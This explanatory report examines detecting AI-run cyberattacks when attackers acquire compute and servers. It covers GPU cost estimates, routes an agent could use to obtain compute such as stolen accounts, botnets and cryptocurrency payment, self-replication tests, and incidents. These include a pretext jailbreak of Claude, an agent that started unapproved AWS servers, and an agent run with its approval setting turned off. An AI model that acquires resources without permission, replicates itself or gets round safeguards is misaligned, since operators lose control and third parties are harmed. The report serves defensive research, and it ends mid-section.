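# Detecting AI-run cyber operations when they acquire computing infrastructure

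## What does it mean to watch for attacks where computing is acquired?

Detecting a cyberattack when computing is acquired means noticing it while the attacker is still renting, buying or stealing the servers, accounts and domain names that the attack will use. Security researchers have long hunted for criminals' servers in this way. The newer idea is to do the same for attacks that an artificial intelligence (AI) system carries out wholly or in part, so that a firm selling computing could raise an alarm before the victim can see any sign of the attack. Researchers have proposed this more often than they have tested it.

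Attacks of this kind have already happened. In September 2025 the AI developer Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that it was sponsored by the Chinese state. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, repeat Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. An agent is an AI model plus software that lets it use tools. It receives a goal, then repeatedly chooses a step, runs it and reads the result. An offensive cyber agent carries out the steps of a cyberattack in this way, with or without a person directing it.

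### Two kinds of computing

Compute means processing capacity, here mainly rented servers and the specialised chips that run AI models. The usual chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers first built it to draw images, but it also suits the arithmetic of large AI models. Developers use GPUs to train a model, by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs are good enough, and then to run it to produce answers or actions, which is called inference. An attacker needs compute for inference but can use a model that somebody else has trained.

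Most people who need servers for a short time rent them. Cloud providers offer servers, storage and networking remotely, which is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer opens an account, adds a payment method and starts machines from a web page or a script. Starting machines, known as provisioning, takes minutes, as does shutting them down.

An AI-run attack uses computing in two ways that are often confused. Model computing is the computing that runs the AI model. Operational infrastructure is everything the attack uses to reach its targets, including servers, domains, accounts, and the proxies that hide where traffic comes from. Its central piece is often a command-and-control server, which sends instructions to compromised machines and collects data from them.

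The breach of Mexican government systems that came to light in February 2026 shows the difference between computing that runs an AI model and computing that carries an attack's traffic. The attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues recount, and so did not need to rent any GPUs. But the instructions and the stolen data went through a virtual private server, a share of a physical machine that a host rents out as if it were a whole one. *Acquire Infrastructure* (2020, since updated), an entry in the public catalogue of attack methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, describes this use of the server.

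Model computing and operational infrastructure come from different sellers, so a firm that sees one may never see the other. They also leave different traces. Model computing comes from GPU clouds, or ready-made from an AI developer, and its likely traces are an order for scarce, expensive chips, a very large download of model files and a heavy load on the processors. Operational infrastructure comes from hosting firms, domain registrars and proxy services. It is cheap, sometimes free where a host offers a trial, and it leaves registration records, security certificates and an internet address that anyone can probe.

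### Where acquisition falls in an attack

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue is the closest thing security professionals have to a common vocabulary. It sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are goals, and techniques, which are ways of reaching those goals. The October 2026 version has 15 tactics for attacks on ordinary company and government networks (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

MITRE's first tactic is Reconnaissance, in which the attacker gathers information about possible targets. The second, Resource Development, covers acquiring computing infrastructure. The attacker enters the victim's network only in the third, Initial Access. After that, the attacker runs malicious code, secures a lasting foothold, gains higher privileges, hides, disables defences, steals passwords, explores the network and moves from machine to machine. The last tactics are collecting data, controlling the compromised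 machines from outside, transferring the data out and doing damage. Real attacks do not follow this order strictly. An attacker whose server is blocked gets another, so acquisition can recur in the middle of an operation.

Within Resource Development, MITRE separates acquiring infrastructure, which covers buying, leasing and renting, from compromising infrastructure, which covers taking over other people's machines, domains or network devices. Other techniques cover opening accounts, hijacking existing ones, writing or obtaining malicious software, and placing it on a server for later use. Access to AI tools has its own entry, which classes a language model as a capability to be obtained, like malware or a stolen certificate. The entries on rented servers mention phishing, staging and command and control, but not renting GPUs to run a model. The catalogue is therefore a much better guide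 to the infrastructure used to carry out an operation than to the computing used to run a model.

MITRE says that the renting of virtual servers is difficult to detect because much of it happens "outside the visibility of the target organization". It says the same of virtual servers that attackers have broken into. Some hosts are also known for asking their customers very little. Preventive controls do not help much either, because the behaviour happens outside the systems the victim administers. MITRE advises defenders that they may do better to concentrate on related stages, such as command and control.

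MITRE writes this advice for the organisation under attack, which cannot see a server being rented in another country. But the host that rents out the server has the account, the payment and the machine. MITRE's pessimism therefore leaves open whether a seller could detect an attacker, and the case for watching acquisition depends on that question. There is some reason for caution, because TeamPCP, a criminal group in MITRE's *Acquire Infrastructure* entry for servers, leased capacity from Google, which does not cater to criminals.

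Outsiders can scan the internet. MITRE notes that once a server is running, a scan may reveal the services it offers, the certificates it uses, or response patterns typical of known command-and-control software. For hijacked infrastructure, MITRE's *Compromise Infrastructure* (2020) adds unexpected changes to a domain's registration as a possible sign, but warns that innocent changes are common. Both methods find infrastructure after the attacker has it, so they can give victims early warning but come too late for a seller to prevent the purchase.

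Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found such traces by starting with an internet address that attackers had used to steal data. Its analysts used the address to find a certificate, then followed a naming pattern in it to another certificate, dating from February 2026, which covered five of the attackers' subdomains. The subdomains' names showed what each was for and which Mexican federal bodies the attackers meant to hit. This evidence had existed since the attackers set up their servers, but the analysts reached it by working backwards from the theft. Finding the same certificate in February, with no address to start from, would have been much harder.

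The time an early warning would give defenders is also uncertain. Preparing a sophisticated operation against a well-defended target now takes months, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, and preparation is often the longest part of an attack. They expect agents to shorten it considerably. If they are right, attackers will use servers sooner after renting them, and a warning that takes a human analyst a week to confirm will lose most of its value.

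### The AI developer, the seller of computing and the victim

Besides the seller of computing, two other parties are placed to notice an AI-run attack. One is the company that developed the model, if the attacker uses the model through that company's service. The developer has the advantage of seeing the requests themselves. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and maps their activity to ATT&CK. It found that 574 accounts, or 69%, had used Claude to develop capabilities, mostly malware. This technique is part of Resource Development, the early stage in which attackers also rent servers. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used Claude to move through a network they had already entered.

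These figures come from Anthropic and cover only accounts that it caught and knew enough about to classify, so they don't measure how many attackers it missed. But they show that a developer can see preparation under way, in far more detail than a bill for server time would give.

The other place to detect attacks is the victim's network. Every intrusion has to reach it, so its defenders have a chance to detect them all, whatever model the attacker used and wherever it ran. But by then the attacker is trying to get in or is already inside. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also expect agents to weaken the usual detection methods, which depend on recognising code or behaviour seen before. They cite PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google documented in 2025, which contains a prompt for Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour.

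One proposal is to use many layers of detection. In the modelling cited to support it, even modest improvements in detection sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker who fails must try again, and each attempt is another opportunity to catch them. This reasoning applies well to the victim's network but less well to acquisition, because an attacker who rents one server and keeps it gives the seller only one opportunity.

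The main argument for watching computing is that a developer can no longer see an attacker who switches to an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Once an attacker does this, no request passes through the developer's service, so the developer has nothing to monitor and no account to ban. The same would be true if the attacker ran a closed model from stolen files. Some firms host open-weight models and sell access to them, and these firms could look at the traffic, but an attacker who downloads the files avoids them as well.

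How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that attackers still often use closed models for the hardest steps, and describe a campaign that used DeepSeek, an open model, for reconnaissance and Claude for assessing vulnerabilities and running offensive tools. They also report that in April 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.1 outscored closed competitors, including a Claude 4.6 model, on CyberGym, a test of vulnerability analysis. The score comes from Z.ai, the model's developer, and a whole attack takes more than the one skill tested. Still, the gap is closing, and defenders should not assume that attackers will need a closed model for long.

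Attackers can also do more harm by combining models. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, cited by Mittelsteadt and colleagues, splitting the writing of malicious code between Llama 70B, an open model, and Claude 3 Opus succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% for a model working alone. Each developer sees only part of the work, and that part may look harmless.

An attacker who downloads a model still needs hardware to run it on. If they rent GPUs, the GPU cloud is the only firm left that has any dealings with the model. An attacker who owns enough hardware doesn't need to rent, a gap Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge when they describe a future attack from an open model on private machines, beyond the reach of both the developer and the cloud host. Operational infrastructure is harder to do without, because traffic to a victim has to come from some address, and few attackers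 want it to be their own. Watching model computing would therefore help only with attackers who run a downloaded or stolen model on rented chips. Nearly all attackers could be watched for through their operational infrastructure, but there an AI-run attack looks much like any other.

### Know your customer

Proposals to involve sellers of computing usually borrow from banking the idea of know your customer (KYC), the duty or practice of establishing who a customer is and watching for signs of misuse. Governments imposed it on banks to stop criminals from moving money under false names. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions, and Congress added a duty to identify customers after the September 11 attacks in 2001. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, has set international standards since 1990.

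American banks must collect the name, date of birth, address and identification number of each person who opens an account, and verify the person's identity with documents or by other means. They must also understand what the account is for, watch for transactions that don't fit that purpose, and report suspicious ones to the authorities. A proposed US rule would extend the identification requirements to cloud providers.

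Monitoring accounts is likely to matter more for catching attackers than checking identity, since a criminal with a stolen identity can pass the check once and then has an account in good standing. Monitoring is easier for banks than for cloud providers because a bank is looking for movements of money, which it can see directly, whereas a new server looks much the same whether it will host an online shop or an attack.

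### Who is doing the acquiring

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks depend on the provider being able to know who the customer is. In an AI-run attack, the customer may be any of several things, and evidence about one is of little use for understanding the others.

The most common case, as far as anyone can tell, is a person who uses AI as a tool. Most of the banned users whom Guru and colleagues studied roughly fit this description. They had Claude write or disguise malware, then used the results themselves. Such people rent servers the way cybercriminals always have, so what investigators know about ordinary criminal hosting should apply to them with little change. The rental itself may show no sign of AI.

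In other operations, people direct the agent, and GTG-1002 is the best-documented example. Its operators ran Claude Code on a machine with Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and connected it to standard intrusion tools, so that the agent carried out commands and decided what to try next. Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum risk score of 100. It used no more techniques than dozens of medium-risk users, but it differed in how the agent chained them together. In a case like this, the people may rent the servers beforehand or tell the agent to do it. Either way, they want the servers and will try to conceal the purchase.

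The remaining case is an agent that acquires resources without anyone's permission. This category depends on permission rather than skill, so it includes an agent that quietly starts one extra server against its operator's wishes, but not one that rents a hundred servers on a criminal's instructions, which is still a directed agent. An agent acting without permission has no legal identity or bank account of its own, so it would have to use its operator's, steal someone else's, or find a seller who does not ask for either. It also helps defenders that the operator, unlike a criminal hiding an agent, would normally want to know that the agent had exceeded its permissions, and may be the first to find an unexplained server on the monthly bill.

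## What computing would an AI-run attack need, and how could it be obtained?

A seller is more likely to notice a large order than a small one, so detection depends partly on how much computing an attacker needs. In March 2026, *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, estimated what a very capable AI attacker would need. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published both this paper and the one by Mittelsteadt and colleagues. The estimate covers a future system that could plan and run attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human supervision. Ee, Rosen and colleagues extrapolated recent trends and gave 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when such a system might become feasible.

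They expect the first system of this kind to need roughly the following:

- tens to hundreds of H100s, a GPU that NVIDIA makes for data centres, or equivalent chips
- software that passes requests to the model and returns its answers
- tens to hundreds of virtual machines, on which the agents do their work
- a network of proxies, so that defenders cannot trace the agents back to the most important machines

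The GPUs and the software that serves the model are model computing, while the virtual machines and proxies are operational infrastructure.

The GPU estimate depends on a guess about the model's size. Ee and colleagues assume 1 to 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Parameter counts of leading models have not grown much lately, so they expect moderate growth, if any, in the next generations. For the virtual machines, they assume that each agent does the work of one person and needs one machine. A hundred machines would then correspond to a hundred human hackers, which is a very large operation. The computing needed also depends on the type of work, since steering compromised machines takes far less than searching software around the clock for unknown weaknesses.

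Attackers could not easily avoid these costs by running the model inside the victim's network. Ee and colleagues estimate that the files of a large open-weight model take up about 150 to 800 gigabytes (GB). The main file of WannaCry, the malware that locked computers around the world in 2017, was about 3.6 megabytes, roughly a hundred thousand times smaller. Defenders would have a fair chance of noticing such large files, or the load on their processors once the model started. Attackers are more likely to place a small program inside the network that sends queries to a model outside it, and they would still need to obtain computing for that model.

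### A worked example

Calculating from memory requirements gives much the same range as the estimate. To answer at a useful speed, a model normally has to fit in the memory of the GPUs that run it. A model of 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes 1,000 GB. An H100 has 80 GB, so the model needs at least 13. Providers commonly rent H100s in servers of eight, so it would need two servers, which have 1,280 GB in total. The remaining 280 GB are working memory, which holds a record of the text the model has already processed. This record grows with the length of the text and the number of agents using the model at once.

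A model with 10 trillion parameters, the top of the assumed range, would need 10,000 GB of memory. Sixteen servers with a total of 128 GPUs would have just enough to hold it.

Lambda's *AI cloud pricing*, the price list of an American GPU cloud, gives $3.99 an hour for an H100, and a 2026 comparison of providers by IntuitionLabs gives the same price for Lambda. Two servers, with 16 GPUs in total, therefore cost $63.84 an hour, or about $46,600 for a month of 730 hours. At other prices in the IntuitionLabs comparison, the same 16 GPUs would cost about $31,400 a month on Runpod's cheapest tier for this version of the chip and $116,800 at Oracle.

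Start-ups seldom publish their GPU bills, but there is some evidence of how many GPUs they order. According to Sacra's *Lambda's H100 Price Advantage*, Lambda attracts developers, start-ups and smaller business teams that need "one to a handful of GPUs". If a handful is five, such a customer would pay between $2,900 and $14,600 a month to run H100s continuously. The attacker's bill in the example is at least three times as high. That might stand out on a new account, but it is not very unusual, since Lambda also lists a 16-GPU system for terms of two weeks to a year, and systems of 64 and 256 GPUs.

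An attacker who needs more than one copy of the model can also run the copies at separate companies, because only the GPUs running the same copy have to work closely together. Ee and colleagues expect attackers to spread their computing across providers and locations, partly so that losing one does not end the operation. A provider may therefore never see an order larger than a single copy requires, even if the operation uses hundreds of GPUs.

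### Newer models and newer chips

One byte per parameter is a high estimate, because developers now release large models that store most of their parameters in four bits, or half a byte. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, an open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters, uses a four-bit format, so it needs roughly half the memory of the worked example. One eight-GPU server could hold it, with little memory to spare.

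DeepSeek V4 Pro is larger, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its final version in August 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Its files take up about 893 GB. *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide for users of vLLM, a popular program for running models, explains how to run it on one server with eight H200s, a successor to the H100 with more memory. This setup limits the text that the model can handle to 800,000 tokens, or pieces of words, instead of a million. Thunder Compute, which rents out GPUs, says the model needs several H200 servers or newer chips, so one H200 server may be tight in practice.

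V4 Pro uses only 49 billion of its parameters for any one token. This reduces the amount of calculation but not the memory needed to hold the model, because the next token may need different parameters. For a text of a million tokens, V4 Pro needs a tenth of the working memory that DeepSeek's previous model needed, so more agents can share the same GPUs.

DeepSeek's smaller model, V4 Flash, needs about 175 GB of GPU memory, according to Thunder Compute, so three H100s would hold it. An attacker's order of that size looks the same as a start-up's, but the attacker gets a weaker model.

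Newer chips can also lower the cost of running a model. Lambda lists NVIDIA's B200, which has 180 GB of memory, at $6.69 an hour. One server with eight B200s could hold the model in the worked example for about $39,000 a month, less than the cost of two H100 servers. NVIDIA claims that its GB200 system does 30 times as much work per watt on V4 Pro as the H200 does, but this claim concerns electricity use, not the number of chips an attacker would have to rent.

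The table compares these cases. The rents are calculated from Lambda's hourly prices. The GPU counts are based only on memory requirements, except for Kimi K3, which is discussed below.

| Model | Memory for the files | GPUs | Monthly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 175 GB | 3 H100s | $8,700 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | about 500 GB | 8 H100s | $23,300 |
| 1 trillion parameters at one byte | 1,000 GB | 8 B200s | $39,100 |
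| 1 trillion parameters at one byte | 1,000 GB | 16 H100s | $46,600 |
| Kimi K3 | at least 1,400 GB | 64, as its developer recommends | $186,400 at the H100 price |
| 10 trillion parameters at one byte | 10,000 GB | 128 H100s | $372,800 |

Ee and colleagues expected AI-run attacks to need less computing over time. They cite the research group Epoch AI's finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of two to three each year. At that rate, it would fall to a tenth in two to three years. They also note that a single gaming GPU can often run a model as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. Model size may also matter less than it seems. Singer and colleagues, whom they cite, found that smaller models with suitable attack software did better against networks of several machines than larger models without it. Ee and colleagues warn that these trends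 may not last, and that progress on standard tests may not carry over to long cyber operations.

However, the best open-weight models keep getting bigger, which could increase the computing an attack needs. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026 and recommends running on 64 or more AI chips. The recommendation is probably meant for companies serving many users, and far fewer chips would be enough to hold the model in memory. But an attacker running dozens of agents at once is in a similar position.

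An attacker who wants the best chance of success has another reason to rent more than the minimum computing, because AI agents performed better in simulated attacks when they used more. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing used for inference, which means that each tenfold increase in computing produced a similar improvement. There was no sign of this levelling off.

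Netlas' *Desktop AI Supercomputers and Automated Cyberattacks* puts the threshold much lower than Ee and colleagues do. It points to a $4,699 desktop computer that can run models of up to 200 billion parameters without any cloud service. The machine's 128 GB of memory is slightly too little even for V4 Flash compressed to 131 GB. The two views are compatible, because a desktop computer may be enough for a modest automated attack and far too little for a months-long campaign against a well-defended network.

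A seller that looks for large GPU orders could catch some ambitious attackers who use the biggest models. But it would miss attackers who settle for a model about a year behind the best, and those attackers will be able to do more as models improve.

### Using a model that somebody else runs

An attacker who calls a commercial model over the internet needs only an account with the AI developer, which charges by the token, and some cheap servers for the agents and their traffic. The breach in Mexico showed that such an attacker needs no GPUs. The group that Anthropic called GTG-1002 worked this way, and Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, notes that it did so despite the risk of exposure.

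An attacker who uses an AI developer's hosted model leaves none of the traces of running a model, so a cloud provider has almost nothing to distinguish the attack as AI-run. If the developer rents its chips from a cloud provider, that provider's customer is the developer, and the attacker's requests are mixed with those of everyone else who uses the model. The firm that rents cheap servers to the attacker might see encrypted connections to the developer's service, but many ordinary programs make the same connections. Ee and colleagues call the developer's power to cut off the account a single point of failure for the attacker, and they expect operators who care about surviving detection to prefer running their own models.

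An attacker who chooses an open-weight model does not have to rent GPUs, because companies also sell access to these models. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot AI charges $3 per million tokens of new input and $15 per million tokens of output for Kimi K3. An agent writing 50 tokens a second without a break for a month would produce about 131 million tokens, which would cost roughly $2,000. Input would add to the bill, since agents reread a lot of text, though Moonshot AI charges only $0.30 per million tokens for input that its system has recently processed. Renting 64 GPUs for a month at Lambda's H100 price would cost about $186,400, so renting would save money only for an attacker with a great many busy agents.

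Thunder Compute similarly concludes that the hosted version of V4 Flash is so cheap that renting GPUs to run the model rarely saves money, and that the best reason to run it oneself is data privacy. The company rents out GPUs, so it has no incentive to exaggerate how cheap the hosted version is. A criminal who rents GPUs is usually also paying extra for privacy, to keep others from reading the requests. But hospitals, law firms and companies with trade secrets can want the same privacy, so a customer's willingness to pay more for it is weak evidence of the customer's intentions.

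Ee and colleagues note that attackers could use commercial models for the hardest steps and run their own model for the rest. They also consider an attacker who can't afford GPUs at first, so starts with a commercial model and switches to its own later. In that case, a GPU cloud provider would receive the first order only after the attack was under way, too late for an early warning.

### Ways of obtaining computing

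Ee and colleagues describe the main ways an AI agent might obtain the computing to run its model. The table groups these into six routes and summarises the obstacles that Ee and colleagues identify. Some of the observers and traces listed are inferred from how each route works.

| Route | Main obstacle | Who is likely to see it | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting on demand from a large cloud provider | Identity and payment checks, limits on each account, fraud controls | The provider and the payment company | Account and payment records, requests for GPUs, usage logs |
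| Renting through a decentralised marketplace | Small supply, and the need for cryptocurrency | The marketplace, the owner of the hardware, and firms that trace cryptocurrency | Payments on a public ledger, records of jobs |
| Long-term contract for reserved GPUs | A vetted business, credit checks and export-control checks | The provider's sales and compliance staff | Contract, company registration, credit file |
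| Buying hardware | Money up front, premises, and people to install it | Resellers, carriers, landlords and electricity suppliers | Invoices, deliveries, power use |
| Using stolen cloud accounts | Getting hold of the login details, then keeping access | The account's owner and the provider | Sudden rise in use, unusual users or settings, unexpected bill |
| Running the model on a network of compromised devices | Mixed hardware, slow and unreliable connections | Device owners, security companies and internet providers | GPU load on the devices, traffic between them |

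Ee and colleagues think renting on demand and stealing cloud accounts are the easiest of these routes, and building one's own cluster is among the hardest. Their ranking is for an agent acting on its own, which would have to persuade or pay people to collect the chips and plug them in. Those people might become suspicious, get caught or steal the hardware. A person who directs an agent still has to pay for the hardware but has none of these difficulties. Most AI-run attacks so far seem to have people behind them, so buying hardware is probably a more serious gap in detection than the ranking suggests.

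The size of the operation limits where an attacker can get computing. Free trials at the large providers are too small to be much use for running a big model. Hyperbolic, a marketplace provider, claims to have hundreds of H100s, so an attacker who needed 16 could blend in with its other customers, while one who needed 200 would take a large part of the supply. A long-term contract could supply hundreds of GPUs, but the attacker would have to deal with staff whose job is to vet the company signing it.

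GPUs have also become harder to get. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rental prices rose by 40%. Akash Network, which runs a decentralised marketplace and cites the same research, says that one-year contracts rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity was fully booked. This interrupts the fall in costs that Ee and colleagues expected. A provider with a queue of customers also risks less business by asking a suspicious customer for more information. But scarcity also makes stolen accounts more attractive, since they may come with GPUs that the real customer has already secured.

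Stealing computing suits an agent whose main skill is breaking into computers, and it requires no payment. Ee and colleagues identify universities and national laboratories as targets, because they have a lot of computing and often weaker security than commercial providers. Checking customers' identities doesn't reveal a stolen account, because its owner is a genuine customer who has passed every check. Defenders have to detect the theft from a change in how someone uses the account.

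Networks of compromised devices present the same problem, since the devices' owners are also victims. Criminals have long used such networks to mine cryptocurrency, a job that is easy to divide between machines. Dividing a large model between home computers is much harder, because the parts must exchange data for every token. Ee and colleagues found only limited theoretical work on using such networks for AI. Compromised devices are a more plausible option for small models that fit on one machine. In a laboratory test, researchers have built a worm that runs open-weight models on the computers it infects.

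## Have AI systems obtained computing on their own?

In tests, AI agents have started cloud servers on their own, and at least one agent has reportedly done so in ordinary use, with its operator's account. Other agents have broken into machines, staged an attack from strangers' accounts and diverted GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. But there is no well-documented case of an agent opening an account with a computing provider, getting past its checks and renting servers for an attack. The evidence on such purchases by AI systems comes from laboratories.

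### Tests of renting and paying

The most relevant test is RepliBench, which the UK's AISI published in April 2025. Its 20 evaluations measure the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet without help. The model would have to obtain its own files, acquire compute and money, copy itself onto new machines and stay there. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the tasks include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing financial services' KYC checks.

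Models had uneven results that year. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, cites the RepliBench paper by Black and colleagues as finding that models could start cloud servers, write code that spreads itself and copy out their own files where security was simple. They had trouble with identity checks, with setting up copies that would keep running, and with realistic security. Models could therefore complete the steps of renting that cloud providers have automated for everyone, but struggled with the checks meant to establish who the customer is.

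Over a longer period the scores rose steeply. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two leading models exceeded 60%. These figures do not show that agents can now get past identity checks. The 11 evaluations cover obtaining model files, obtaining compute, copying the model onto it and persisting there, but not obtaining money. AISI mentions identity checks in connection with financial services, so they may well fall outside the 11 evaluations, though AISI does not say whether any of the 11 includes one.

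AISI also compared the five best models of the third quarter of 2025 across RepliBench's main areas, this time including the ability to obtain money. The models were best at obtaining compute and money, and weaker at copying themselves onto machines and keeping their access. This is somewhat better evidence that models are learning to obtain what sellers require, but a model could average well across several tasks and still fail the identity check every time.

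An agent needs only the early skills, the ones at which models did best, to rent a proxy or a command-and-control server for a cyberattack, because its model can keep running where it already is. Moving the model onto rented GPUs requires the later skills too. If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, agents will be able to rent infrastructure for attacks well before they can move their models onto rented GPUs.

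AISI cautions that its tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and that a real agent would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance of succeeding at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four in about 13% of its attempts (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). It could try again, but each failure may leave a rejected card or a half-finished account that somebody could find. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to. AISI had seen no model attempt it spontaneously. These results cover models released up to October 2025, so they probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do.

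### Tests in which nobody sells anything

Other researchers have tested self-replication using computing that the agent already has. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) placed agents on a cluster run by Kubernetes, a system that spreads programs across many machines. The agents had routine jobs, such as balancing the load on a service or keeping it available, and access to the cluster's files, manuals and logs. The study tracked whether they created working copies of themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds a harsher scenario in which an automatic process keeps shutting services down to reclaim resources, which gives agents a reason to copy themselves.

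Such tests examine whether an agent takes more than its share of the computing its operator already pays for. The results matter to the operator, who gets the bill, but the agent never has to prove its identity to a seller in these tests.

An agent that breaks into a computer does not have to pass an identity check. Palisade Research, a security research lab, had agents break into a remote computer, install the necessary software, copy model files across and start a working replica, which then attacked further computers. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% in a year. In one run, an agent based on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 moved between computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Claude and GPT models cannot access their own model files, so the researchers had them install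 Qwen on the target instead.

Palisade measured the 81% under favourable conditions. Its agents had to find the weaknesses themselves, but the researchers told them which machines to attack, and those machines had weak defences. Palisade also built a simulator that chains the measured results together. In the simulation, an agent using Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, but Palisade assumed an unlimited supply of targets and calls the result an upper limit. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find badly protected machines with powerful GPUs. The largest open-weight models need whole servers of these GPUs, and such servers are much rarer than badly protected computers.

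### Paying without a name

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an agent with no legal identity might operate without a bank account. It would earn cryptocurrency, keep it in a wallet that it controls, and spend it on model access, servers and storage. OpenRouter and AI/ML API, which sell access to models, already accept cryptocurrency, as do some newer cloud services. The paper describes such an agent as an emerging possibility that could be built by combining existing components. Even then, the agent might not earn enough to pay its own bills, which is probably the harder problem.

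An agent with access to its operator's cloud account can obtain computing directly. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that in May 2026, an agent assigned to scan DN42, a hobbyists' network, used its operator's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account to start five large servers without anyone approving them. Each had 48 virtual processors and 192 gibibytes of memory. After 24 hours, the operator owed $6,531.30 for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

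The report comes from a small news site, so its details may not be reliable. If it is right, an agent provisioned real servers from a real provider under a genuine customer's account. The agent was scanning a network, which is how many attacks begin, but it was not attacking anyone. The problem was that nobody had set a spending limit.

### Operations that people directed

The tests measure what agents can do when researchers ask them to. In real attacks, criminals and spies choose which tasks to delegate to agents, and renting servers does not seem to have been a priority.

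GTG-1002 used Claude Code against about thirty organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people chose the targets, built the attack framework, and persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. Anthropic describes Claude's role at this stage as minimal. The estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work refers to tactical operations, such as finding weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting data. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing and delivering the exploit, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

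The framework did need operational infrastructure. It ran commands on machines dedicated to penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), and it needed a way for hacked systems to call back and confirm that an exploit had worked. Anthropic does not say who rented any of this or who opened the Claude accounts. People must have arranged at least the first account, because the group could not use Claude without one. Claude may have set up more servers later, but nothing in the report suggests that it did, and Anthropic notes that it could see only the use of Claude.

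Anthropic noticed the campaign through the group's use of its AI. The attack lasted long enough to trigger detection, and at its peak the group sent several requests a second, far faster than a person could. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. The description of the campaign does not mention anything the hosting companies saw.

In the July 2026 attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance, it is clearer that a person got the server. The person installed Hermes, an open-source AI assistant, on a rented server and turned off the setting that makes it ask before running risky commands. The Hacker News' *Hacker Runs Hermes AI Agent Unattended for Post-Exploitation at Thai Finance Ministry* (2026) reports that the person was already inside the ministry's network by then. The agent did the repetitive work of scanning machines, reading the results and choosing what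 to check next.

No AI developer was monitoring this operation. Hunt.io, a threat intelligence firm, and the researcher Bob Diachenko found the agent's logs on a web server that showed its list of files to any visitor. The operator had left them there along with 585 files and 470 megabytes of attack tools. Scanning the internet from outside exposed the operation, but this depended on the operator's carelessness and happened after the agent had been through the ministry's files.

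Later in 2026, Anthropic reported more operations of this kind in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and what CyberScoop calls an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) relays the company's finding that people often oversaw the work rather than doing it themselves. Someone overseeing an attack could still rent a server in a few minutes, so this finding does not establish that the AI also acquired the infrastructure.

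One criminal operation delegated the acquisition of computing to an AI agent, which stole it. In summer 2026 the security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy for studying attackers, that looked like an AI system left open to the internet. An agent that Symantec named Skynet attacked it. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, Skynet searched for exposed AI systems, took them over, stole login details and installed software that mined cryptocurrency. Its instructions included more than 70 offensive tools and allowed up to 100,000 steps without a person's approval.

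Skynet did its mining on victims' servers and charged its use of hijacked models to their accounts. Symantec interpreted the design as self-sustaining, because each break-in could pay for the next. Skynet was still a directed agent, since people had written its instructions and authorised it. But it comes closer than GTG-1002 to an AI system that obtains its own computing, and it didn't have to pass a seller's sign-up check.

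Symantec learned as much as it did because the agent sent its full instructions to the decoy. An agent that hijacks a model has to send the model instructions, so defenders who run decoys can read them, an advantage they lack with ordinary malware. It is uncertain how far Skynet got elsewhere. Symantec counted more than 127,000 requests to the decoy from tens of thousands of internet addresses, but did not say how many attackers sent them or how many real systems Skynet took over.

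### The attack on Hugging Face

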